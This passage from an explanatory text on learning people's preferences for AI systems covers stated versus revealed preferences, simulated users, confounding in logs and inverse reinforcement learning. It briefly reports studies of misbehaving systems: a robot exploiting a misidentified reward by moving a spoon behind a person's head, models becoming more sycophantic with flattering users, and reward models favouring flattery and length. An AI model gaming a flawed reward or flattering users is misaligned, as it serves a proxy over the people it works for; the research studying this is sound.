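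### What people say matters to them

A designer could try to avoid these biases by asking people directly what they care about. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, tested this on 1,396 of the original PRISM participants. Before talking to any model, these people had rated how much seven qualities in an AI mattered to them, including being factual, creative and safe. They later rated 29,347 answers. Chen and colleagues compared different answers to the same prompt to separate what each person rewarded from what the person had asked about.

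Length was the strongest influence found on ratings, although the survey had never mentioned it. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others received 5.56 more points out of 100. Lists and headings also raised ratings, and refusals lowered them.

How well the stated priorities predicted people's ratings depended on how Chen and colleagues measured the seven qualities. They first used features of the text, such as varied vocabulary for creativity, or the density of numbers and names for factual content. People who gave a quality higher priority did not reliably give higher ratings to answers with more of the matching feature, and the average effect of 0.09 rating points was too small to distinguish from zero. When they instead measured each quality by how other participants had perceived the model that wrote the answer, the effect rose to 0.93. For example, people who valued creativity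 tended to prefer models that others found creative, but didn't prefer answers with a more varied vocabulary.

A mismatch between what people say and what they choose may reflect poor measurement rather than a lack of self-insight. Most of the text features were poor measures of what people perceived, and a designer who scores "factual" by counting the numbers in a text would misjudge even a person with perfect self-knowledge.

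Concrete requests were more informative about concrete features than abstract priorities were. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones, and people who had asked for longer answers gave it more. Chen and colleagues detected no relationship between the weight people gave length and the relative importance they gave the seven abstract priorities. For the evening assistant, "should I stop at eleven?" is probably a better question than "how important is your health, from 0 to 100?"

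Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, report a starker mismatch. They wrote 16 scenarios about work emails that differed in urgency, the effort of replying, the importance of the sender, and whether the request was routine. Fifty professionals each saw 15 pairs and chose which email they would rather have an AI draft. Only effort clearly influenced the 750 choices. Its correlation with how strongly people wanted help was 0.60, while the correlation for urgency was about zero. Yet when people ranked the four factors, urgency came first.

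They then predicted the choices with three simple scoring rules. Weights based on what people said (40% on urgency, 30% on effort) predicted 57.7% correctly, equal weights 58.9%, and weights based on the choices themselves (nothing on urgency, 55% on effort) 61.3%. Lai and colleagues suggest that people overstated urgency because urgent emails are stressful and therefore easy to remember, and because "I need to meet a deadline" sounds more professional than "I want to avoid the effort".

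The study is weaker evidence against asking people than its title implies. Participants ranked effort a close second to urgency, with an average rank of 2.18 against 2.06, and the 40% and 30% weights exaggerate that gap. The choice-based weights had an advantage because they were tested on the same 750 choices they were derived from. The choices were also hypothetical, since nobody received a draft. Even so, urgency, which participants ranked as their main reason, made no detectable difference to their choices.

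### Examples or instructions

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compares choices with written instructions as evidence of what people want, using an experiment with real money at stake. In it, 267 people chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and then wrote an instruction telling an AI agent how to choose for them. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received a person's choices and another received the instruction, and both predicted what that person would choose in 13 new pairs. Predictions were 74% accurate with the choices, 71% with the instructions, and 65% with no information about the person. As few as two choices could match the accuracy of the written instruction, as long as the questions weren't too easy.

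The problem seems to be people's writing, not language itself. When Claude wrote an instruction from a person's 13 choices, an agent that read only that instruction reached 73%. Claude's instructions were more than six times as long as the human ones and included much more about expected value. Choices helped most for people whose decisions departed from the standard theory of rational choice under risk, perhaps because their preferences take more words to describe.

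These are averages, and participants differed widely. Choices worked better for 46% of them, instructions for 28%, and the two did equally well for the rest. People couldn't tell which group they were in. When Ellis and Huang let them decide which agent should act for them, 56% of those for whom it mattered picked the more accurate one, which is statistically no better than chance. Letting the viewer choose between "learn from what I watch" and "follow my settings" therefore respects her autonomy but may not give her the more accurate assistant. It would be safer to collect some choices and some instructions from her and test which predict better for her.

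### How much one person's data adds

In PRISM-X, personal data added little to predictions of what a person would prefer, and the personalised model beat the pooled one by about 1.5 rating points out of 100. Most of the benefit came from training on many people's preferences, including strangers' preferences. The prompted model did worse than the ordinary one, largely because its answers were shorter. Kirk and colleagues warn that they used small models and simple prompts, and that personal profiles probably work better with leading models.

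Chen and colleagues measured the value of personal data more directly, by predicting which of two answers a person would rate higher. A simple model of what people in general like was right for 65.8% of pairs. Adding a person's stated priorities didn't improve accuracy, and adding demographic data lowered it by 0.55 percentage points. The most useful personal information, which included people's written comments on other conversations, raised it by 0.13 points. Using a more flexible general model, without personal data, raised it by 1.11 points.

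This does not show that people want the same things. Chen and colleagues found stable differences between individuals, especially in how much they liked long answers. But a typical participant had held only six conversations, which made individual tastes hard to estimate. When the researchers split each person's conversations in half and estimated their tastes from each half, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of 0.02. When they simulated people who did differ by the estimated amounts, the same small amount of data produced correlations almost as low.

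A streaming log with thousands of entries is a different situation, and bedtimes probably vary more between people than opinions about short chatbot answers do. The designer should still start with a good general model and use personal data only if it improves on that model. A general model can be accurate on average and still be unfair to a viewer with unusual tastes.

### Simulated users

Studies with real participants are slow and expensive, so many researchers test personalised systems on language models that simulate users. Kirk and colleagues checked this practice by having GPT-4o play each of their participants, using the person's demographics and their own descriptions of their values and what they wanted from AI.

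As a group, the simulated users scored the four models almost exactly as people had, with a correlation of 0.98 or more, though this is a modest achievement with only four models. Predictions for individuals were much worse. After reading a participant's actual conversations, the simulated user identified that person's favourite model 40.1% of the time. When it held its own conversations instead, this fell to 32.3%, against 25% for guessing. People weren't perfectly consistent either, but the model they rated highest was also the one they ranked first in 68.8% of cases, far above the simulation's accuracy.

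The simulated users also behaved differently from real people. When they held their own conversations, they ranked the first model in the list as best 44.9% of the time and the last one 7.2% of the time, while people showed only a slight preference for the last position. They wrote polished, agreeable messages, avoided politically sensitive subjects such as abortion, and resembled one another far more than real people do. The model tended to reply more sycophantically when real users wrote more sycophantic messages, but with simulated users it became less sycophantic. A designer who tested only on simulations could therefore miss this escalation.

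GPT-4o was an old model by 2026, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have since built better simulators. Until someone shows that the newer simulators can predict individuals, they are suitable for finding crude faults before a trial with real people, but not for supplying evidence about what a particular viewer wants.

### Which source to believe

The studies of emails and lotteries both scored each source of evidence by how well it predicted people's choices. By that measure, behaviour seems to be a better source than statements, and Lai and colleagues conclude that systems should learn from what users do instead of asking them. But the measure gives choice data a built-in advantage, and it doesn't test whether the choices were good for anyone. A model could predict perfectly that the viewer will play a fourth episode even if she would be better off stopping. Ellis and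 Huang recognise the difficulty, noting that people's true preferences may be unclear when they are impatient or want to look good.

When sources disagree, the designer needs to know why. Suppose the viewer says that sleep matters more to her than television, and then watches until one. There are at least three possible explanations:

- She is wrong about her own priorities, as Lai and colleagues' participants may have been about urgency. Her choices are then the better evidence.
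- She said what sounds sensible. Again her choices are the better evidence.
- She meant it, and gives in to temptation at night. Her statement is then the better evidence, and an assistant that learns from the log will work against her.

Other evidence can help distinguish these cases where prediction accuracy can't. The designer can ask her the next morning whether she is glad she stayed up, and can also offer to have the assistant stop at eleven. If she accepts in private and keeps the setting for months, she probably didn't accept just to look good. Morning reports of how rested she feels would show whether the late nights left her tired.

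In the meantime, a reasonable default is to use each source where its errors do the least harm. The log is good evidence of which drama she would enjoy, and a mistake there would mean one dull evening. Her considered statements should have more weight in deciding how late to watch, where temptation is strongest.

The designer should decide openly whether the log or the settings take priority when they conflict. Otherwise, a language model given both would follow whichever its training favors. When Ellis and Huang gave an agent both a person's choices and their instruction, and the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instruction 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 followed it 49% of the time.

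### Preferences that form when someone asks

All of this assumes that the viewer already has a preference for the designer to find. Many psychologists agree with Tan and colleagues that people often construct their preferences on the spot, particularly in unfamiliar situations. If they are right, sources sometimes conflict because the viewer formed one preference when she filled in the settings page and another when the credits rolled, not because of errors in measuring a single underlying preference.

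People's broad wishes seem to last. Kirk and colleagues showed returning participants what they had written two years earlier about how an AI should behave, and 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. It is easy to agree with one's own words, and nearly half of the participants edited theirs, but the edits were mostly small. People are more likely to construct their judgements of particular cases on the spot than their broad wishes.

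Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, respond by helping people to construct their preferences with more thought. Their system works through a conversation:

1. It shows the person a few varied examples of an agent's behaviour, and the person says whether each is acceptable and why.
2. A language model guesses which features the person is relying on and suggests others that they might consider.
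3. The person explains which of these matter, and can go back and revise their earlier answers.
4. The system asks about the example it is least sure how to classify.
5. A language model reads the whole conversation and uses it to judge new behaviour on the person's behalf.

In the first experiment, 21 people judged whether an agent gathering apples near other agents' orchards was behaving respectfully. They used 12 different criteria, and only one pair of participants relied on the same set. After the conversation, the system matched people's judgements with 68% accuracy, compared with 59% for a version without the reflective steps and 50% for guessing. In the second experiment, nine people judged dilemmas for self-driving cars, and accuracy was 65% with reflection and 53% without.

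Reflection took about 16 minutes on average in the first experiment and 18 in the second. Participants labeled 50 examples in less time, and the labels were sometimes more useful. A small neural network trained on 30 of a person's labels reached 79% accuracy in the car experiment. The same approach reached only 59% in the apple experiment, where people disagreed more about what respect meant. Talking things through seems most useful when people mean different things by the same word and the designer can collect only a few examples.

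The improvement is also hard to interpret because participants labelled the test examples after the conversation, which may have changed their views as well as revealed them. Several did revise their idea of respect because of features the system had suggested. Blair and colleagues count this as a benefit of reflection, and it may be, but a company could use the same technique to lead people towards preferences that are cheap to satisfy. One check is to question some people without offering suggestions and see whether their answers differ.

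### Consent and collecting less

People care how an AI learns about them. On average, participants in PRISM-X rated the acceptability of methods that rely on their explicit judgements at 74 out of 100, compared with 53 for methods that infer things about them without asking. They were most comfortable with the use of stated preferences and ratings, and least comfortable with the use of psychological traits and physical responses. Sleep data from the viewer's watch might be the best available evidence of how much late nights harm her, but she may well find its use intrusive.

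Kirk and colleagues obtained consent for their experiment and for linking the new answers to those from two years before. A designer who wants to combine the viewing log with sleep data should also ask for consent to do so, because together they reveal what neither does alone.

Benthall and Shekman treat data minimisation, which means collecting and keeping data only where a legitimate purpose requires it, as a possible part of the duty of loyalty. The evidence on how much data is enough is mixed. Two well-chosen questions predicted choices between lotteries as well as a written instruction did, but six conversations were far too few to learn how much someone likes long answers. The designer can measure how much each source improves the assistant's predictions and stop collecting data from sources that don't help. A morning question about how rested the viewer feels might make the watch unnecessary,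 and she can decline to answer it.

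## Correcting for how the data came about

Almost everything in the viewer's log depends on what the service offered her and when. Suppose it promotes new thrillers on Fridays, when she has no alarm set for the next morning. She plays most of them and stays up for a second episode. A reward model fitted to the log would score thrillers and late nights highly whatever the day, so the assistant would offer her both on a Tuesday. The day of the week is a confounder, meaning a factor that affects both which options a person is offered and how they respond. Another year of the same log would not reduce the error, because the service would still be promoting thrillers on Fridays.

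### Choices people never faced

To act well on a Tuesday, the assistant needs to know what the viewer would choose in situations the log doesn't contain. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) approaches this with potential outcomes, which statisticians use to estimate the effects of treatments. For every prompt x and pair of responses y and y′, a person has a potential outcome L(x,y,y′). It equals 1 if they would prefer y and 0 if they would prefer y′, whether or not they ever see the pair. The log contains only the comparisons that took place (X, Y, Y′), the preference recorded for each (L), and any context the designer kept (C), such as the type of user or the day.

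Getting from the log to the potential outcomes takes three assumptions:

- Consistency: the recorded preference is the one the person has for that comparison. In symbols, if (X,Y,Y′) = (x,y,y′), then L = L(x,y,y′). This fails if the next episode started automatically while the viewer was asleep and the log counts it as her choice.
- Unconfoundedness: among people with the same recorded context, those who met a comparison would answer it no differently from those who didn't. In symbols, L(x,y,y′) is independent of (X,Y,Y′) given C. The promoted thrillers violate this if the log omits the day of the week.
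- Positivity: every comparison that matters had some chance of occurring in every context. In symbols, P(X=x, Y=y, Y′=y′ | C=c) > 0. This fails if the service never offers her a documentary on a Friday.

When all three hold, the designer can work out how many people would prefer y:

P(L(x,y,y′) = 1) = sum over c of [ P(C=c) × P(L=1 | x,y,y′,c) ]

The formula splits the population by context. Within each context, unconfoundedness lets the people who saw the comparison stand in for those who didn't. Consistency lets their recorded preferences stand in for their potential ones, and positivity guarantees some records to use. P(C=c) must be context c's share of the people the agent will serve, which may be very different from its share of the log. The formula predicts choices, but several reward functions can fit even perfect choice data.

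Positivity can't realistically hold for whole texts, because almost no prompt and pair of answers occurs twice. A weaker condition is enough if people respond to a limited number of underlying features, such as how detailed, accurate or polite an answer is. The log then has to cover the combinations of these features, and a model that has recovered them can predict people's preferences between texts it has never seen. But if every accurate answer in the log is also long, we can't tell from the data whether people want accuracy or length.

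Kobalczyk and van der Schaar ran one experiment on each of these weaknesses. The first used UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers scored on several qualities, to study what happens when features overlap too little. The second used HH-RLHF, a set of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness, to study confounding by users' objectives, where what someone wants affects both the questions they ask and the answers they prefer. Ordinary reward models failed when the assumptions didn't hold, and models built to separate the causal features from the rest were more robust. They conclude that designers should intervene in how they collect data, because better modelling can't fully make up for the limits of observational data.

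### Experts and novices

An example with invented numbers shows how large the error can be. Experts prefer a detailed answer to a short one 80% of the time, and novices 30%. Half of an assistant's users are experts and half are novices, but the experts supply 90% of the logged comparisons because they ask most of the technical questions. The detailed answer therefore wins 75% of the logged comparisons (0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30%), but it would win only 55% if all users were equally represented (0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 30%).

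| Whose preferences | Detailed answer wins | Fitted Bradley-Terry gap (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| The log | 75% | 1.10 |
| All users | 55% | 0.20 |
| Novices | 30% | −0.85 |

The gap is the natural logarithm of the odds, so 75% gives ln(0.75 / 0.25) = 1.10. An agent trained on the logged data would treat the detailed answer as clearly better for everyone, even though novices prefer the short one by nearly as wide a margin.

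If the log records who is an expert, the designer can correct for this by weighting each group's comparisons by the group's share of users divided by its share of the log. An expert's comparison gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56, and a novice's gets 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. In a log of 1,000 comparisons, experts chose the detailed answer 720 times and novices 30 times. Weighting turns these counts into 400 and 150, so the detailed answer wins 550 of 1,000 weighted comparisons, or 55%.

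This correction makes the estimate less precise. Half of it now rests on 100 novice comparisons, so its standard error is about 2.4 percentage points, compared with 1.4 if each group had supplied 500 of the 1,000 comparisons. The 55% figure also describes neither group, so using it to choose one answer for everybody amounts to a vote between types of user. An agent that knows the user's type can instead give each group the answer it prefers.

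If the log doesn't record the type, the designer sees only that the detailed answer won 750 times out of 1,000 and can't weight the results by type. A population in which everyone preferred the detailed answer 75% of the time would produce the same log, and correcting that log would be a mistake. More data from the same source wouldn't distinguish the two cases.

### When people can choose only what they see

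Recommender systems have a particularly severe form of the problem, called exposure bias, because they decide what people see and then learn from the result. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) proposed analyzing a recommendation like a medical treatment, whose effect is hard to judge if doctors give it mainly to the patients they expect to benefit. The standard correction, inverse-propensity weighting, gives each observed rating a weight of 1/p, where p is the item's propensity, the probability that its rating ends up in the log.

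Say the viewer's service has 100 dramas, which she would rate at 4 stars on average, and 100 documentaries, which she would rate at 3. The true average is 3.5. The service pushes dramas, so she ends up rating 80 of them and only 10 documentaries, and the average of her ratings is 3.89. The propensities are 0.8 and 0.1, so the weighted estimate is

(80 × 4 / 0.8 + 10 × 3 / 0.1) / 200 = (400 + 300) / 200 = 3.5

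When training a model, the designer weights the model's prediction errors in the same way, instead of the ratings. *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* (2024) gives a one-line proof that this works when the propensities are right. An item appears with probability p and counts 1/p times when it does, so on average it counts p × 1/p = 1 time, as it would in a complete log.

Small propensities make the estimate sensitive to individual ratings. Each documentary rating counts ten times, so if the viewer happens to rate one documentary two stars too low, the estimate for the whole catalogue drops by 0.1. A film with a propensity of zero can't have a weight.

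The propensities may also be wrong. If she starts only documentaries she already expects to enjoy, her ten ratings overstate how much she would like the other 90, and counting each one ten times doesn't correct this. *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) shows that inverse-propensity estimates stay biased when an unrecorded factor affects both what people rate and how they rate it. The same is true of "doubly robust" estimates, which add a model of the missing ratings to protect against bad propensities. A few ratings of randomly chosen items help, but using them only to tune the existing propensity and rating models still leaves some of the bias.

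Missing feedback is also hard to interpret, because a person who likes an answer may copy it or may just read it and leave. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, model a person as copying an answer only if they like it and are also inclined to act. They simulated such feedback from three datasets with known labels and measured how much of the variation in the true labels each method recovered (R², where 1 is perfect).

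| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive: uncopied means disliked | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Inverse-propensity weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Doubly robust | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| ImplicitRM (their method) | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

The two standard corrections still counted every uncopied answer as a dislike, so they helped little, and on HelpSteer they did slightly worse than no correction. ImplicitRM instead estimates the chance that someone who didn't copy an answer still liked it. For example, if 80% of people like an answer and half of them copy it, then 40% of people copy it, and two-thirds of the other 60% like it.

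The weakness is that the log shows only the 40% who copied the answer. It would look the same if none of the silent 60% liked it. Wang and colleagues prove that their method is unbiased if its estimates of these hidden groups are correct, but their accuracy depends on assumptions about how liking and copying vary between answers. Their simulated users also followed the rule that the model assumes, so the results are little evidence of how the method handles accidental clicks, which Wang and colleagues leave to later work.

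A designer can sometimes reduce exposure bias by choosing what to compare. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, studied votes on 1.17 million answers from Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. Because popular questions attract more votes to all their answers, they ranked each answer only against others to the same question. This is easy to do and requires no propensity estimates, but answers posted early or shown at the top still have an advantage.

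### Features that predict the choice without mattering

The options themselves can also mislead if they have spurious features, which correlate with people's preferences in the data without making an option any better. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) carried out the first systematic study of how such features affect learned rewards. They trained reward models on 52,326 simulated comparisons for each of three robot tasks, then trained robots to maximise those rewards.

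| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the examples showed a spoon approaching the mouth from the front. The model learned to reward a smaller signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of a smaller distance. Both fall as the spoon approaches from the front, but the signed difference keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot got a higher reward by moving the spoon behind the person's head. The learned reward was 277 for this behaviour and 124 for competent feeding, so poor optimisation doesn't explain the failure. Test accuracy didn't reveal the problem because the test comparisons had the same gap in coverage as the training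 ones. In the reaching task, deleting irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds drastically improved the robot's performance, but a designer can do that only if they know which inputs are irrelevant.

Reward models for language have similar faults. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrote answers to make them longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer, while trying to keep everything else the same. The reward models' choices differed from the majority view of three people in 39.4% of cases. Averaged across the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was +0.36 for the models and −0.12 for people.

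Part of the cause was in the training data. When only one answer in a pair was structured, raters had picked it 65.5% of the time. Yet models and people disagreed least about structure, at about 15%, because people did like lists. A designer who treated the preference for lists as spurious would have removed something people wanted. The same caution applies to length, which Chen and colleagues found had the strongest influence on people's ratings.

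Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, explain why more data of the same kind doesn't help. Take a model with a weight q on quality and a weight l on length. Scale both features so that the squared difference between two answers averages 1, and suppose the product of the two differences averages 0.5, because better answers tend to be longer. Winners exceed losers by 0.4 on quality and 0.3 on length, on average. When reward gaps are small and b = 1, the fitted weights approximately solve

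q + 0.5 × l = 2 × 0.4

0.5 × q + l = 2 × 0.3

which gives q = 0.67 and l = 0.27. Every number in the equations is a property of the population, so a larger sample only estimates the wrong weight on length more precisely. If winners were longer only because they were better, their lead in length would be 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and l would be zero. The trouble comes from the extra 0.1, which might arise because raters are impressed by length or because the service showed long answers in a flattering light.

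To correct for this, Moya and colleagues add ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in the spurious feature, and choose each winner by coin toss. In the example, adding one tie with a typical length difference for each real comparison changes the second equation to 0.5 × q + 2 × l = 0.6. The weight on length falls to 0.11, and the weight on quality rises slightly to 0.74.

They tested this on a language model that chose between invented hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while details such as lobby size were only correlated with it. Ordinary training reached 92% accuracy on similar hotels but 64% when the correlation was reversed. Training with ties kept accuracy at 92% on similar hotels and raised it to 87% on the reversed ones. Ties are harder to build for real answers, which don't come with a list of which features matter. *Robust Reward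 Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) builds some easily by pairing two answers with a question that neither addresses, so that features such as bullet points can't make either one better.

Ties also differ in how much they help. If a model already scores both answers equally, training on the pair changes nothing. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) therefore choose the ties whose two answers the current model scores most differently. This reduces reliance on spurious features about as much as random selection does, but with fewer ties. Finding these ties requires only running the model on each candidate pair.

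Most fixes target one known bias at a time, according to *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025), and this can move the problem elsewhere. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a penalty for long answers. Its answers became shorter but also overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. The same training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused both changes. They prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can distinguish removing a bias from shifting it to another feature, even if the tester knows the true reward. The designer therefore has to examine what the agent produces after training against the corrected reward, and track several features at once. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published fixes and found that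 none had been reported with enough evidence to show that it worked.

### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | Cost | What it still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised exposure | Some worse suggestions, and slow collection | People respond to random suggestions as they will to the agent's later ones |
| Recorded context, with weighting | Little money, but some privacy | The record includes every important confounder, and every group appears in it |
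| Targeted comparisons | Writing, checking and sometimes labelling new pairs | The designer suspects the right features, and the edits change nothing else |
| Bounds | No new data, but often no clear answer | The known shares and limits are correct |

Randomising what people see requires the fewest assumptions about why they saw it, because chance decides. It also needs little data. In the expert and novice example, 100 comparisons from randomly chosen users would estimate the true 55% to within about 10 percentage points, while the 1,000 logged comparisons are 20 points off. With the viewer's agreement, the assistant could shuffle a short list of suitable films one evening in ten. It shouldn't randomise anything that could do her real harm, and shuffling would give no information about films left off the list.

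Recording context complements shuffling because it makes use of the other nine evenings. The day of the week and the films on screen are easy to log and reveal little about her that the service doesn't already know. The service can then use the shuffled evenings to check the weights. If the weighted log predicts her choices on those evenings badly, the record is missing something important. Targeted comparisons are more useful for reward models trained on text, because logs are unlikely to contain enough short, excellent answers and long, useless ones.

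When none of these is possible, the designer can still calculate the range of estimates that the data allow. Suppose the log doesn't record who is an expert, but a survey shows that experts are half of the users and supply 90% of the comparisons. If novices never preferred the detailed answer, experts must have preferred it 75 / 0.9 = 83% of the time to produce the log's 75%, which puts the figure for all users at 42%. If novices always preferred it, experts must have done so 72% of the time, which puts the figure for all users at 86%. The true figure is between 42% and 86%, so the data don't establish which answer most users want. An agent given only the 75% estimate would send everyone the detailed answer, but the range would give it a reason to ask users which answer they want.

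## Recovering a reward function from behaviour

Once the designer has corrected the log as far as possible, they can start inferring rewards from it. The Boltzmann rule already does this for single choices, such as a drama against a documentary. A whole evening is harder, because a second episode at ten affects what the viewer can still do at eleven and how tired she is the next day. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) deals with such sequences in four steps:

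1. Record trajectories, meaning the states a person passed through and the action they took in each.
2. Assume a choice model that links rewards to actions, such as the Boltzmann rule applied to action values.
3. Find the rewards that make the recorded trajectories most likely under that model.
4. Use those rewards to predict what the person will do in settings that the data didn't cover, and check the predictions.

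The usual choice models assume that people choose well apart from random mistakes. A temptation that pushes someone the same way every night breaks that assumption and must be modelled separately.

### Making the behaviour likely

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out to model how taxi drivers choose routes. They describe each trajectory by its feature counts f, which for the viewer might be episodes watched and hours of sleep lost. The trajectory's reward is a weighted sum of these counts, θ · f. Many probability distributions over trajectories would reproduce a person's average counts. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with maximum entropy, which is the most spread out, because any other would favour some trajectories for reasons that the counts don't support. When every action has a certain outcome, that distribution is

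P(trajectory) = exp(θ · f) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(θ · f) over all possible trajectories. This is the Boltzmann rule with b = 1 and whole trajectories as the options. The objective to maximise is the log-probability of everything in the log:

L(θ) = sum over recorded trajectories of [ θ · f − log Z ]

The slope of θ · f is f, and the slope of log Z is the average f that the model predicts. Averaged over the recorded trajectories, the gradient is therefore

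observed feature counts − expected feature counts

If the viewer watches more episodes than the model predicts, the search raises the weight on episodes. It ends when the predicted counts match the observed ones.

Suppose that out of 100 evenings she went straight to bed on 10, watched one episode on 30 and watched two on 60, losing an hour of sleep each time she watched two. Her averages are 1.5 episodes and 0.6 hours lost. With both weights at zero, the model gives the three kinds of evening equal probability, so its averages are 1 episode and 0.33 hours lost, and the gradient is +0.5 for episodes and +0.27 for lost sleep. The weight on lost sleep rises at first because she loses sleep when she watches a second episode. It falls as the weight on episodes grows, and the model's averages match hers when the weights are 1.10 per episode and −0.41 per hour lost. If her late nights were good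 decisions, an hour of sleep is worth a little over a third of an episode to her.

Real problems have too many trajectories to list. Ziebart and colleagues work backwards from the end to find the probability of each action, then forwards from the start to find how often the person should reach each state. Their formula is only an approximation when chance affects what happens next. A later version, maximum causal entropy, handles chance properly by giving the person a bonus for varied actions. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) called it the most popular formulation of IRL at the time. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a reason to think it somewhat realistic. A traveller who might slip up may prefer a direct train to a slightly faster route with several connections, since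 missing one connection would delay them by more than the time saved.

For the fourth step, Ziebart and colleagues used data from over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They learned weights for 22 features of a route, such as miles of each type of road and the number of left turns, from a fifth of the usable trips. They predicted the routes of the other 7,403 trips from their start and end points. On average, 78.8% of a route's length matched the prediction, against 72.4% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route. The learned reward therefore reflects something besides speed. But the test trips used the same road network as the training trips, so another reward that led to the same routes would have predicted them equally well.

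### A probability for each reward

Maximum-entropy IRL returns one set of weights. Bayesian IRL instead gives every candidate reward a probability, starting from a prior (how plausible the designer finds each reward before seeing the data):

P(reward | data) is proportional to P(data | reward) × P(reward)

Suppose each episode gives the viewer a reward of 1, and the designer thinks an hour of lost sleep is equally likely to reduce her reward by 0.5 or by 2. The maximum-entropy formula gives a two-episode night a probability of 55% if the reduction is 0.5, compared with 21% if the reduction is 2. After one such night, the probability that the reduction is 0.5 rises from 50% to 72%, and after three in a row it is 94%. The designer can use the remaining uncertainty to help decide how boldly the agent should act on the estimate.

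An early version of Bayesian IRL, from 2007, applied the Boltzmann rule to each action separately. Ziebart and colleagues show that this can give equally good routes different probabilities. If there are three equally good routes from A to B and two share their first road, a driver choosing action by action takes that road half the time and then splits between its two routes. Each of those routes gets 25%, and the third gets 50%. Maximum entropy gives each route a third. The difference was small in the taxi test, where the action-by-action model matched 77.3% of the distance.

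### Rewards that fit equally well

A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes every policy optimal. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, Ng and Russell addressed this by turning IRL into an optimisation problem, with a further criterion for choosing among the rewards that fit. Although the Boltzmann rule leaves other ambiguities, it eliminates the zero reward without such a criterion, because a person with no preferences would choose at random, and most people don't.

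For example, a man might walk from home through a park to a cafe. This is the only route, each of its two steps has a reward of −1, and his only decision is whether to set out. One explanation is that he values the cafe at 10, so the trip is worth 10 − 2 = 8. Another is that he values the park and the cafe at 5 each, so the trip is worth 5 + 5 − 2 = 8. Both predict the same chance of his going on any given day, so observing more walks would not help to choose between them, and in the Bayesian version their odds would stay at the prior odds.

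Then the city opens a direct road from his home to the cafe.

| Reward | Through the park | Direct road | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cafe worth 10 | 10 − 2 = 8 | 10 − 1 = 9 | Takes the road |
| Park worth 5, cafe worth 5 | 5 + 5 − 2 = 8 | 5 − 1 = 4 | Keeps to the park |

An agent that orders him a taxi along the new road helps him a little if the first reward is correct, but spoils his outing if the second is.

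Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which changes to a reward different kinds of data can't detect. The best known is potential shaping. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′:

new reward = old reward + discount × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

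Over a sequence of steps, the potential added on entering a state cancels the potential subtracted on leaving it. The remainder depends only on where the person starts, which no action can change. In the cafe example, without discounting, a potential of 5 in the park and 0 elsewhere turns the first reward into the second, because it adds 5 for entering the park and subtracts 5 for going on to the cafe.

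Potential shaping alone would leave the reward for the new road at 9, because it adds Φ(cafe) − Φ(home) = 0. The two explanations disagree because nobody could take the road while the designer was collecting data, so any reward for it would have fitted. Under "cafe worth 5", that reward happens to be 4.

The table uses the definitions in Skalse and Abate, with invented examples.

| Change | Example | What it leaves the same |
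|---|---|---|
| Positive scaling: multiply every reward by one positive number | Count the cafe as 20 and each step as −2 | The ranking of all policies |
| Potential shaping: add discount × Φ(s′) − Φ(s) | Move 5 from the cafe to the park | The ranking of all policies |
| S′-redistribution: alter the rewards for different next states but keep each action's average | A film that delights (6) or bores (0) with equal chance becomes worth 3 either way | The ranking of all policies, while the chances stay the same |
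| Optimality-preserving change: alter anything, provided the same actions stay best in every state | Make a bad film slightly bad or disastrous | Only which policies are best |

S′-redistribution also allows any change to the reward for a step that can't happen, as with the unopened road.

### Which ambiguities matter

Whether an ambiguity does harm depends on how the designer will use the reward. Behaviour that follows the Boltzmann rule or maximum causal entropy, with a known consistency parameter, determines the reward up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution. Since neither transformation changes the ranking of policies, the designer can safely use any reward that fits the behaviour, as long as the circumstances and the discount factor stay the same.

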